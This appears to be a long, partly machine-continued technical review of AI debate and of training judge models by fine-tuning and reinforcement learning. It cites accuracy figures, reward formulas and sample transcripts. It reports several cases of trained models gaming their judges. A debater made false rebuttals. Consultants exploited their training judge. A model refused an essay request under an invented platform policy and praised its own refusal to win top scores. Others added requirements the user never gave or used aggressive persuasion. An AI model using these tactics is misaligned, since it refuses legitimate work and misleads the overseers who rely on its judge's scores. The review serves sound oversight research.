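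Most of the 9-point gap between debate and single consultancy comes from giving the judge the case for both answers. Hearing both sides separately accounts for about 4 points, and seeing them together adds about 3. Only about 2 points depend on the debaters having an opponent, and almost all of that is on the harder questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. Debate is meant for hard questions, so that is where one would want an advantage, but the gap is too small to count as strong evidence.

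The models' behavior differed more than the accuracies did. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this was barely significant because the numbers varied widely, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Quotations are the only part of a speech that the judge can rely on, so the debater's change is more useful. But not all of the extra words are evidence. In one published sample debate about what a man planned to ask his girlfriend, the trained debater arguing that he planned to propose includes a long quotation in which the man kicks a broken elevator door.

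A separate experiment with one speech per side isolates the effect of the training objective. In this format, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and the only difference is whether the models trained against an opponent. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start. From halfway through training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with every version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultant. Debate and double consultancy had tied in the team's earlier single-speech experiments, which varied the debaters mainly through the choice of model and best-of-N. More thorough training against an opponent seems to have opened the gap.

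### No sign that rebuttals helped

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work largely because debaters would expose each other's mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence of this. The judge was as accurate on debates with one speech per side, where neither side can reply, as on debates with two. The small gap between debate and double consultancy also suggests that rebuttals did little to help the judge.

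The sample transcripts suggest one reason. In the debate about the girlfriend, the trained debater claims in its second speech that its opponent's quotation is not in the story, then gives a "correct" wording that is identical to the quotation. It had made a similar complaint in its opening speech, before the opponent had said anything. The 8-billion-parameter model had apparently learned to imitate rebuttals without learning to check whether they were true. The judge can see which quotations the software has verified, so a false complaint like this gives the judge little useful information.

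Later experiments on other tasks give mixed results on rebuttals. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used stronger models on programming problems and logic puzzles, with the whole problem visible to the judge. One model proposed an answer and another agreed or disagreed with it. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge, and the critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit. They did not study whether rebuttals help during training, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found some evidence that they do. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker fixed judge, and when they weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it faster. Letting the model that proposed the solution answer its critic offset this. Rebuttals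 may therefore matter more when debaters are under pressure to win and capable enough to find real mistakes, neither of which was very true of an 8B model after two rounds of DPO.

### Does the judge depend on the transcripts it learned from?

Two results bear on whether the fine-tuned judge works only on debates like those in its training data.

When the first consultant model argued alone, the fine-tuned judge sided with it only 36% of the time. An unbiased judge would be near 50%, and GPT-4-Turbo without fine-tuning had favoured the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues suspect the rate was low because the transcripts were unfamiliar. The judge had learned from consultancies by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, and a small Llama model argues less well, or at least differently. As training went on, the consultant's success rate rose to about 50%.

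The judge's accuracy did not change over the consultant's training, so the arithmetic above can be applied to that rise using the overall figure of 68% at both ends. At the start, a + b = 0.72 and a − b = 0.36, so the judge accepted 54% of the consultants who were right and 18% of those who were wrong. At the end it accepted 68% and 32%. Training raised the acceptance rate by 14 points whether the consultant was right or wrong. The judge had become no better at telling a true argument from a false one, even though its final acceptance rate looks healthier.

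Consultancy is especially exposed to this problem. The judge is instructed to reason from absence, ruling against a consultant whose arguments are weaker than they would be if the answer were correct. To do that, it needs an expectation of how good a consultant normally is, which it can only have got from its training transcripts. A weak consultant with the right answer then resembles a strong one with the wrong answer. In a self-play debate, both sides have the same weaknesses, so a judge that finds the style unconvincing will mark both down and can still pick the better case. This would explain why debate accuracy was reasonable even with the starting model, but the researchers did not test it directly.

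Their second piece of evidence comes from GPT-4o, which they used as a judge without fine-tuning. They compared how often each saved version of the debaters and consultants won under GPT-4o and under the judge used in training. The correlation between the two sets of win rates was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The debaters had learned to persuade in ways that also worked on a judge they had not trained with. The consultants had partly learned what worked on their training judge in particular, which is the beginning of judge exploitation.

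The 0.98 correlation is less reassuring than it looks because it measures whether the two judges agree about who wins, not whether the winner was right. It also ignores any constant difference between the judges, such as one being harsher throughout. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo come from the same company and may well share weaknesses, in which case a debater that exploited one would do equally well with both. The contrast with the consultants is also partly statistical. Their win rates moved only from 36% to about 50%, while the debaters' moved from 31% to 67%, and the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow.

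The 4-point gain may have come from debate training making the debaters' speeches more like the quotation-heavy transcripts the judge was trained on, so that the judge was working on more familiar material by the end. Alternatively, the speeches may have contained better evidence, which would help any judge. Measuring the accuracy of several differently trained judges on the same sets of debates would help distinguish these explanations. The later section on whether a trained judge weighs arguments better or only knows its debaters covers broader tests of transfer.

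### How far the results reach

The experiment used one fine-tuned judge and one task. Debate is meant to bridge a gap in ability between judge and debaters, but here the judge was the stronger model, and the experiment simulated the gap by hiding the story from it. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that access to a text may be a poor substitute for a difference in reasoning ability, and that stronger debaters might find ways to confuse the judge that an 8B model could not. Michael noted in his talk that a Google DeepMind team had found no benefit from debate on closed-book tasks, where there is no hidden text to quote.

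The judge was not trained on transcripts from the new debaters. This makes the 4-point gain easier to interpret, but it leaves open whether fresh human verdicts on those debates would have improved the judge or made the consultant's low success rate disappear. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had proposed collecting such verdicts. Michael concluded from the experiments so far that models are not very good at judging or debating, so a competitive result will probably take a great deal of human feedback.

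The result also concerns the judge's answers and provides little evidence about the debater's. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the debater never had to decide what was true, and it received the same reward for defending either answer well. Michael said that making the supervisor more accurate is only part of the goal, and that the rest is to train models that are themselves more accurate. Kenton and colleagues measure the model's own accuracy, in a setup where the model writes a solution before a critic attacks it.

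## Can a judge be trained by reinforcement learning?

Khan and colleagues trained a judge to copy human judges' reasoning, and it became less accurate. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge to give only a name and a percentage, without reasoning. With reinforcement learning, a judge can learn to reason without examples to copy. It writes out its reasoning, ends with a verdict, and gets a reward if the verdict matches the label. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely.

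### One training step

Most recent work on such judges uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose a debate has the correct answer A. The model reads the transcript and writes eight separate responses, each with its own reasoning and verdict. Five pick A and get a reward of 1, and three pick B and get 0. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

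advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the five correct responses each have an advantage of +0.77 and the three wrong ones −1.29. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages, with a cap on how much one step can change the probabilities. A response that reached A through a bad argument gets the same advantage as one that used a good argument. Training discourages bad arguments only because, over many debates, they lead to wrong verdicts more often.

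Because the advantage is relative, rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same updates as rewards of 1 and 0. A more serious consequence is that the judge learns nothing from a debate when all eight verdicts are wrong, since every advantage is then zero. If the judge gets a debate wrong 99% of the time, this happens on about 92% of the debate's appearances in training. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward is therefore weakest on the most misleading debates, whereas supervised fine-tuning corrects the judge most strongly on them because its loss is largest on confident mistakes.

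### Rewards for the verdict and for the confidence

The reward also determines what happens to the judge's confidence, which debaters need as a training signal. Suppose the judge believes A with probability 0.7 and writes a confidence next to its verdict. Under a right-or-wrong reward it expects 0.7 whatever confidence it writes, so it loses nothing by claiming certainty. Under a squared-error (Brier) penalty, a judge that reports confidence q in A expects to lose

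0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

Suppose the judge is penalized by the squared error of its reported confidence, and its verdicts are right 70% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 if it reports 1.0, so it does best by reporting its actual accuracy. The penalty also helps with debates that fool the judge every time. A wrong verdict is penalized 0.36 at 60% confidence and 0.90 at 95%, so eight wrong responses to the same debate no longer all score the same, and the judge can at least learn to be less confident.

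If the researchers read the confidence from the probability of the verdict token, as Arnesen and colleagues did, a right-or-wrong reward makes the judge overconfident. When A is right 70% of the time, a judge that picks A with probability 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, and one that always picks A earns 0.70, so training pushes the probability towards 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts overconfidence from this reward and describes an alternative, in which the reward is 1 or 0 for the verdict minus the probability the judge gave to it. If the judge now picks A with probability 0.9, picking A earns −0.2 on average and picking B earns +0.2, so training lowers the probability of A. At 0.7 both earn zero on average, and the probability stops moving. The average update follows the gradient of the Brier score at half its size.

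That method suits judges that answer immediately. A model that reasons first has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes the verdict, so the probability of the verdict token is close to 1 even when the reasoning could easily have gone the other way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found this in question answering and trained the model to write its confidence instead. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. The reward for correctness is included because, with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

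*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that the plain Brier penalty is larger for a correct answer than for a wrong one only when the stated confidence is below 0.5. At a confidence of 0.2, the penalty is 0.64 for a correct answer and 0.04 for a wrong one. This doesn't affect a debate judge that picks the more likely of two answers and states a confidence between 0.5 and 1.

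Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers depend on several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. This resembles a hidden-passage debate, where the judge has to notice that neither side has quoted the decisive evidence. The right-or-wrong reward gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six data sets unlike the training questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. Good calibration therefore transferred only in part, and nobody has shown that it transfers to judging arguments.

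A calibrated probability is also a safer reward for a model trained against the judge. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to avoid harmful answers, with rewards from a commercial safety judge. Harmful answers that the judge confidently rated safe became rarer in all 11 runs that used the judge's probability as the reward, but more common in both runs that used only its yes-or-no verdict.

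### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Three 2025 projects used GRPO to train judges to pick the better of two answers to a user's question, and tested the judges on data from other sources.

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on comparisons that GPT-4 had scored. The reward was 2.0 for a correct verdict and −1.5 for a wrong one, with smaller bonuses for matching GPT-4's scores. One bonus, which they call a confidence reward, adds 0.2 when the verdict is right and the gap between the judge's two scores is at least as wide as the gap between GPT-4's. It does not penalise an unjustifiably wide gap, so it does not reward calibration. The 7-billion-parameter judge was 1.7 points better than the same model after supervised fine-tuning on the same data when tested on new comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and 4.7 points better on comparisons labelled by people.

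In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 training pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. For ordinary requests, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. For mathematics problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved by 7.2 points on answers that can be checked, such as mathematics and code, but by only 0.4 on human preferences.

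| Judge | Test | Before training | Other training on the same data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, 3B | human-labelled comparisons | 68.5% | 70.6% (supervised) | 77.7% |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | human-labelled comparisons | 64.0% | 73.6% (supervised) | 78.3% |
| J1, 70B | checkable answers | 65.7% | 70.2% (preference optimization) | 72.9% |
| J1, 70B | human preferences | 65.9% | 65.6% (preference optimization) | 66.3% |

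These tests favour JudgeLRM. *J4R* (2025) points out that JudgeLRM's evaluation covered only two benchmarks, neither of which tests reasoning. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested JudgeLRM on three other benchmarks, where it averaged 64.3%, compared with 73.9% for their own 7-billion-parameter judge. Both papers present competing judges, but they suggest that a judge can do well on one new data set and badly on the next.

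RM-R1 adds a stage before reinforcement learning. The judge learns to imitate about 8,700 pieces of reasoning in which a stronger model explains why the labelled answer is better. The 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 81.2% across the three benchmarks, against 77.4% for supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone. The advantage on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 to 7.1 points.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough. The scores support this only weakly. On the one benchmark where they tested each ingredient, the judge scored 85.8% before training, 90.8% with reinforcement learning and better instructions, and 91.4% with the imitation stage added. The judges' reasoning is stronger evidence. Asked to compare two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, a judge without the imitation stage preferred one for being comprehensive and well organised. The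 full version put the most weight on medical accuracy and chose the other, which was the labelled answer. In a debate, a judge that rewards comprehensiveness would be easy to mislead by padding speeches with quotations.

Reinforcement learning also reduced position bias but did not remove it. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge on every pair in both orders, yet the 8-billion-parameter version changed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when they swapped the answers, down from 44.1%. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders lowered this to 28.7% and left accuracy about the same. The 70-billion-parameter version changed its verdict on 21.9%.

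### What happens when models train against a reasoning judge

A judge that does well on a fixed benchmark may still be a poor reward, because a model trained against it learns to exploit its errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, tested this on ordinary requests, such as those for essays and advice. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores, from 0 to 9, as a larger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b.

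Some of these judges learned to output the score immediately. Others first learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning and score, then went through GRPO with the reward

(81 − (judge's score − reference score)²) / 81,

or −1 for an invalid output. Being one point off pays 0.99 and being three points off pays 0.89. The reinforcement learning mostly fixed formatting. It cut the share of malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to under 1%, and the researchers credit it with little else.

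After training, both kinds of judge agreed with the reference judge about equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning reached 85.9. The researchers then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three other small models for up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge scored the results.

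Models trained against judges without reasoning ended up with nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge eventually collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising, slowly at first and then very fast from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

The late jump came from cheating. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a trained model refused, claiming that a platform policy banned essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The reference judge gave this 9 out of 9. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they read. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions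 to target the trick did not stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 in a separate benchmark, where the cheating model beat its comparison model in about 90% of creative-writing tasks, a better result than Gemini 2.5's.

The reference score is a poor measure of which judge is better to train against, because a reasoning judge that copied the reference judge's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses. A model that learned to fool one would then fool the other too. Judges trained by reinforcement learning without the copying stage led to the same collapse as judges without reasoning, and shorter reasoning also led to more collapse. These comparisons show which judges stay close to the reference judge, but not which ones lead to better essays.

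Liu and colleagues got similar results with a judge that compared two answers, which is closer to debate. With reasoning, the judge agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% without it. The model trained against the reasoning judge learned to add requirements to the user's request, choosing ones that its own answer met and the other answer might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements. A debater could similarly redefine the question in its own favour, although its opponent could point this out.

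### Would this work on debates?

No published experiment appears to train a judge by reinforcement learning on debates in which the two sides defend assigned answers. The closest may be *Meta-Moderator* (2026), which trains a model on exchanges between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. After each round, the moderator decides whether to continue the discussion, and gives a final answer. But the two copies have no assigned sides and may change their answers, so the setup doesn't encourage either to mislead the moderator.

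The training procedure would be easy to apply to debates. Like the comparison data, a debate gives the judge a question, two answers and a label, and researchers can generate many debates from one question with a known answer. The arguments about rewards also apply, because they depend only on the judge having a probability to report. Swapping the order of the debaters and rewarding only consistent verdicts should reduce position bias.

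The gains in accuracy are less certain to carry over to debate. Whitehouse and colleagues observed their judge learning to write its own reference answer and check both responses against it, and RM-R1's judge is instructed to solve reasoning problems before comparing answers. That probably explains much of the improvement on checkable answers, and why the improvement on human preferences was small. In a hidden-passage debate, the judge cannot work out the answer itself. On questions where it can, the debate adds less. Elasky and colleagues found that their debates helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge alone. An experiment that trains debate judges by reinforcement learning would therefore need to test the judge with and without the debate. Otherwise, researchers could mistake better problem solving for better judgement of arguments.

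The wrong answers in the comparison data were also not written to persuade a judge. J1's judge learned from answers that were bad because they responded to a distorted request, whereas a debater defending a wrong answer tries to make it look right. Persuasion tactics escalated quickly in Kenton and colleagues' training runs with a weakened judge. The critic swayed the judge easily, and the model that had proposed the solution responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Judges trained on ordinary answers have had little practice with such tactics, and the right-or-wrong reward teaches them least about the tactics that always fool them. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on adversarial outputs, which a later section discusses.

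The imitation stage raises a problem specific to debate. The best judges here learned from the reasoning of a stronger model, but debate is meant for cases where people cannot yet trust the stronger model. In an experiment with known answers, researchers can discard any reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict. Where nobody knows the answer, they would have to filter the reasoning using human verdicts, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer could get through.

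## Does a trained judge weigh arguments better, or only know its debaters?

A judge's measured accuracy can rise without any improvement in its judgement. Wahi (2026) describes an extreme case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. One language model rated code quality from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the entire scoring guide, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The software filled in a 3 for each missing rating, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been.

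Anyone who read that judge's output would have noticed, but a fine-tuned debate judge can gain accuracy in ways that are harder to spot. Some of those gains disappear when the debaters, the questions or the task change. The debaters are certain to change, since new models replace old ones and training against the judge alters them.

### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

A judge can memorize the answers to its training questions. One question can supply many training debates, so a judge may see it repeatedly, always with the same option marked correct. If the correct answer is that a captain was lying, for example, the judge can learn that answer and choose it without relying on the debate.

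A trained judge can also guess from the answer options. Question writers may make correct answers a little more specific than wrong ones, or give them some other recognisable style. The blind models in Khan and colleagues' study found no such hints, but they had not been fine-tuned on QuALITY's labels, and a few hundred labelled questions could teach a model patterns it had missed.

Some of a debater's habits correlate with whether it is arguing for the right answer. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer. They reduced this by rewriting the prompts and by choosing the most tempting wrong answer, which is easier to defend. A judge trained on debates that still contain some concessions would learn to look for them. That would help it judge those debaters, but a debater trained to win will soon stop conceding, and another model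 may never have conceded. By contrast, invented quotations are a bad sign whichever debater uses them, so a judge that learns to discount them has become better at judging.

Finally, a judge can favour length or position. Khan and colleagues documented four biases in their model judges, none of which they had fine-tuned for these tests:

- **Length.** In a tournament between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters with limits of 100, 200 or 300 words per speech, the debaters with higher limits got higher Elo ratings. The researchers had seen the same problem when debaters revised their speeches after criticism. The revised speeches won more often, but they were also much longer.
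- **Position.** GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive to the order of the answers as people were. GPT-4-Base, the version without chat training, always chose answer A.
- **Overconfidence.** The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% in debates where a swap reversed its verdict. It was lower on average, but in about a quarter of these cases it was still above 98%.
- **Sycophancy.** The judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, against their instructions.

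Fine-tuning can strengthen such biases. If the correct side happens to write longer speeches in the training data, training on gold labels rewards a judge for favouring length. Fine-tuning can also remove biases, which raises accuracy without making the judge better at weighing arguments. Suppose a judge picks answer A in 20% of debates whatever the debaters say, and is right in half of those and 75% of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70%. If training removes this bias, accuracy rises to 75%, although the judge is no better at the debates it already decided on the arguments. The gain is useful and would carry over to new debaters, but it can't be repeated once the bias is gone.

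### Tests that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results, so researchers can test for each one.

| Possible source of the gain | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hints in the answer options | Train a blind judge on the same questions and labels | The blind judge improves too |
| Memory of questions or stories | Test on new questions about new stories | The gain is smaller on new stories |
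| Position | Swap the two sides and judge again | Verdicts change with the order |
| Length | Hold both sides to the same length | The gain shrinks |
| Habits of particular debaters | Test on debates by models absent from the training data | The gain is smaller with new debaters |
| Habits that debaters lose as they improve | Test on stronger versions of the same debater | The gain shrinks as the debater gets stronger |
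| Features of one kind of task | Test on other tasks | The gain disappears |

The blind judge needs the same training as the judge it is compared with, because an untrained blind judge only shows what the model knew at the start. If a trained blind judge rises from 50% to 56% on new stories, up to six points of the debate judge's gain may come from the answer options. The test stories must also be new, because QuALITY has several questions per story, and a judge that learned the plot from one question can use it to answer another.

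Swapping sides can mean changing the order of the speeches, which tests for position bias. It can also mean making each debater argue for the other answer, which tests whether a debater wins because it is persuasive or because it had the easier answer. Khan and colleagues did both. They also asked for speeches of 100 words, and they rejected any outside 70 to 150 words because Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested.

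When two different models debate, a judge trained on gold labels can learn that one of them is usually right. Training on self-play debates prevents this, because both sides have the same style. The judge can still learn how that model sounds when defending a wrong answer, so testing the judge on new debater models is still necessary.

### Reading the results on a grid

Suppose researchers fine-tune a judge on debates between two models, then test it on new debates between those models and on debates between two other models.

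| Debaters in the test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Not seen in training | 70% | 71% | 1 point |

About one point of the 8-point gain transfers to new debaters, while the rest depends on something about the two models in the training data. Someone who tested only on those two would report all eight points as an improvement in judgement.

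Wahi's system raises a warning when the score on training cases goes up and the score on held-out cases does not. It would not raise a warning here, because the held-out score rose by one point. It should instead compare the sizes of the two gains, which takes plenty of data. If each of the four scores comes from 1,000 separate debates, the standard error of each gain is about 2 points, so the true held-out gain could easily be zero. Judging the same debates before and after training reduces the error, because much of the chance variation comes from the debates themselves.

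Both rows should use new stories, because memory of the questions would otherwise raise both gains and lead the researchers to overestimate how much transferred. Each row also needs its own score before training, because some models' debates are harder to judge than others'. If the untrained judge had scored 64% on the new debaters, a score of 71% after training would be a 7-point gain, and almost all of the improvement would have transferred.

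### How fine-tuned judges do on new questions and new models

The closest thing to a completed grid comes from mathematics rather than debate. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to say which of two solutions to an olympiad-style problem was correct. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, so the judges could not use differences in style between models. The researchers split the models that wrote the solutions into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then tested a judge trained on the weaker group on solutions from the stronger one, much as a debate judge would have to judge next year's debaters.

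A judge counted as correct only if it picked the right solution in both orders, so always picking the first solution scores 0% and guessing at random scores 25%. The results are for the largest judge, Mistral-24B, trained by preference optimization on about 70,000 pairs from the weaker group.

| Test pairs | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems seen in training, weaker models | 41.0% | 76.6% | 35.6 |
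| Problems seen in training, stronger models | 37.7% | 72.2% | 34.5 |
| New problems, weaker models | 40.8% | 68.6% | 27.8 |
| New problems, stronger models | 38.0% | 65.4% | 27.3 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older models' answers have trouble with newer, stronger models, because the scores fall in the "stronger" rows. But the untrained judge's scores fall by almost as much. Solutions from stronger models seem harder to judge in general, and the gain from training is nearly the same for weaker and stronger models. The gains differ more for the two smaller judges, and in opposite directions. On new problems, Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.6 points with the weaker models and 6.2 with the stronger ones, while Ministral-8B gained 22.6 and 25.7. These figures give little sign that the judges had merely learned the habits of the models they trained on.

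New problems made more difference. The 24-billion-parameter judge gained about 8 points less on them than on problems it had seen. It could not have memorised the solutions to the seen problems, because those were new, but it could remember which final answer was correct. The gap was smaller for the smaller judges, about 3 and 5 points, perhaps because they remembered less. A debate judge trained on many debates about the same few hundred stories could also remember the correct answers.

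Training on the stronger models' solutions, rather than the weaker models', still helped. It raised Mistral-24B's score on the stronger models' solutions to new problems from 65.4% to 69.7%. The paper's text reports a larger gain of 7.6 points, which doesn't match its raw scores. Judges trained on the stronger models also did about as well on the weaker models' solutions as judges trained on the weaker models. So when researchers replace their debaters with better ones, collecting new transcripts to train the judge is probably worthwhile, and doing so should reduce accuracy on the old debaters only slightly, if at all.

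It is uncertain how far this carries over to debate. The models wrote their solutions to solve the problem, not to win. A judge can find the error in a wrong solution by checking the steps, and the error looks much the same whichever model made it. But a debater defending a wrong answer chooses what to show the judge, and different models may choose differently. Part of the gain may also have come from removing position bias, since the untrained 8-billion-parameter judges scored between 28% and 34%, not much better than chance.

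Moving to a new task is probably harder for a trained judge than moving to a new model. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) claims that a judge fine-tuned on a single task with a fixed prompt becomes a "task-specific classifier" that has overfitted its training data. Judges built on different models but trained on the same labels agreed with one another much more closely than with GPT-4. Those models are old, but the result still matters for debate, because agreement between two judges trained on the same transcripts is weak evidence that either is right. The correlation of 0.98 between Arnesen and colleagues' judge and GPT-4o is more informative, because GPT-4o had not been fine-tuned on their data. JudgeLRM, a more recent judge, also transferred badly. Its accuracy was high on one set of human-labelled comparisons but much lower on three other benchmarks.

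Debate judges have been tested much less. Arnesen and colleagues measured their judge's 5-point gain on debates by Llama-2 and Mixtral, which were largely unfamiliar to a judge trained mostly on people and GPT-4 models. This is the best evidence so far that training a debate judge does more than familiarize it with its debaters. But they didn't report the gain on familiar debaters, so it is unknown how much of it was lost on unfamiliar ones. They also didn't train a blind judge. The judge's low acceptance rate of 36% for the first consultant model suggests that unfamiliar speakers did affect it, at least when nobody was arguing the other side.

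Khan and colleagues' gold-label judge also seems to have transferred to a new kind of debater, since it was trained on debates between people and the study's own debates were between models. As noted earlier, though, less position bias could explain its gain.

Some experiments have tested judges on stronger versions of the same debater, but those judges had not learned from that debater. Arnesen and colleagues' judge became more accurate as their debater improved, and Kenton and colleagues report that their judge's performance held up while reinforcement learning strengthened the debaters. These results do not show how a judge trained on the early, weaker versions would perform. No published study appears to train a debate judge on some debater models and report its gain separately on others.

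### What training does to the value of the debate

Even if a trained judge's gain transfers everywhere, it may have little to do with debate. Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker, untrained judge decide whether a proposed program or puzzle solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic present.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 74% of the solutions are correct, a judge that always says "correct" has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge's verdict was right, and counted how often the judge had checked the solution instead of summarising what the speakers said.

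| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the solution, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
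| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

For three of the five pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. It was slightly worse than the judge for the gpt-oss pair and 0.7 points better for the weaker Qwen pair, which is within the noise. The gap between the debaters' solving and checking skills did not predict the result. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those whose debates didn't help.

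Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. With a critic, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them and rejected correct ones about as often. With simpler judge instructions, the first Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points, so the size of the gain depends on the prompt. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and in the other two the critic lacked an advantage and the judge stopped checking. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

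If the condition holds more widely, training a judge on the task would reduce how much it gains from debate, although Elasky and colleagues trained no judges. Training makes the judge better at recognising correct answers by itself, which narrows the critic's advantage. Suppose the critic is right 85% of the time and the judge alone 70%. In the three successful pairs, judges that read the critic's speech scored within 3 points of the critic, so say this judge reaches 85% with the debate, a gain of 15 points. If training raises the judge's own accuracy to 84%, it still reaches about 85% with the debate, so the debate adds only about one point.

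Training on debates could also have the opposite effect. The gpt-oss judge checked solutions in most cases without a critic, but in under a third with one. Fine-tuning might teach such a judge to treat the critic's objections as claims to check. This would help most where the critic has an advantage the judge isn't using, but the gpt-oss critic had no advantage. Both effects could occur in the same training run, and the judge's final accuracy would not be enough to tell them apart.

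One remedy is to ask the judge for its answer before it reads the debate, as Carro and colleagues did with their untrained judges. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was 85.3% accurate, about the same as GPT-5.2. After it, GPT-5.2 was more accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell to about 79%, though this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). If the researchers had measured accuracy only after the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 would have looked like a passable judge that the debate had helped less than it helped GPT-5.2.

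Training a judge on debates can also improve its answers without a debate, so researchers also need a control judge trained on the same questions and labels without any debates. In a hidden-passage debate, this control is the trained blind judge, which should stay near 50% accuracy if it has no hints or memory of the answers. When the judge can see the whole problem, the control may be nearly as accurate as the debate judge.

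### A trained judge next to one that never saw a debate

That is roughly what happened in an experiment on scam videos. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide whether a YouTube video was a scam. The judge saw 12 frames, the title, the description and the transcript. A prosecution debater argued that the video was a scam, and a defence debater argued that it wasn't. Software checked that every quotation and frame reference matched real material in the video. The experiment used 5,290 videos for training and 1,324 for testing.

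A debater trained on a video will probably argue about it more fluently than about one it has never seen, so a judge trained on such debates might learn from unrealistic examples. The researchers therefore split the training videos in half, trained one debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the other half, a method they call cross-fitting. The judge's training data also included debates written by GPT-5.5 and some videos without a debate.

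| Judge (Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters) | Accuracy | Harmless look-alikes wrongly called scams |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no debate | 82.3% | 34.8% |
| Untrained, with debate | 80.9% | 39.6% |
| Trained without debates, no debate | 92.7% | 7.6% |
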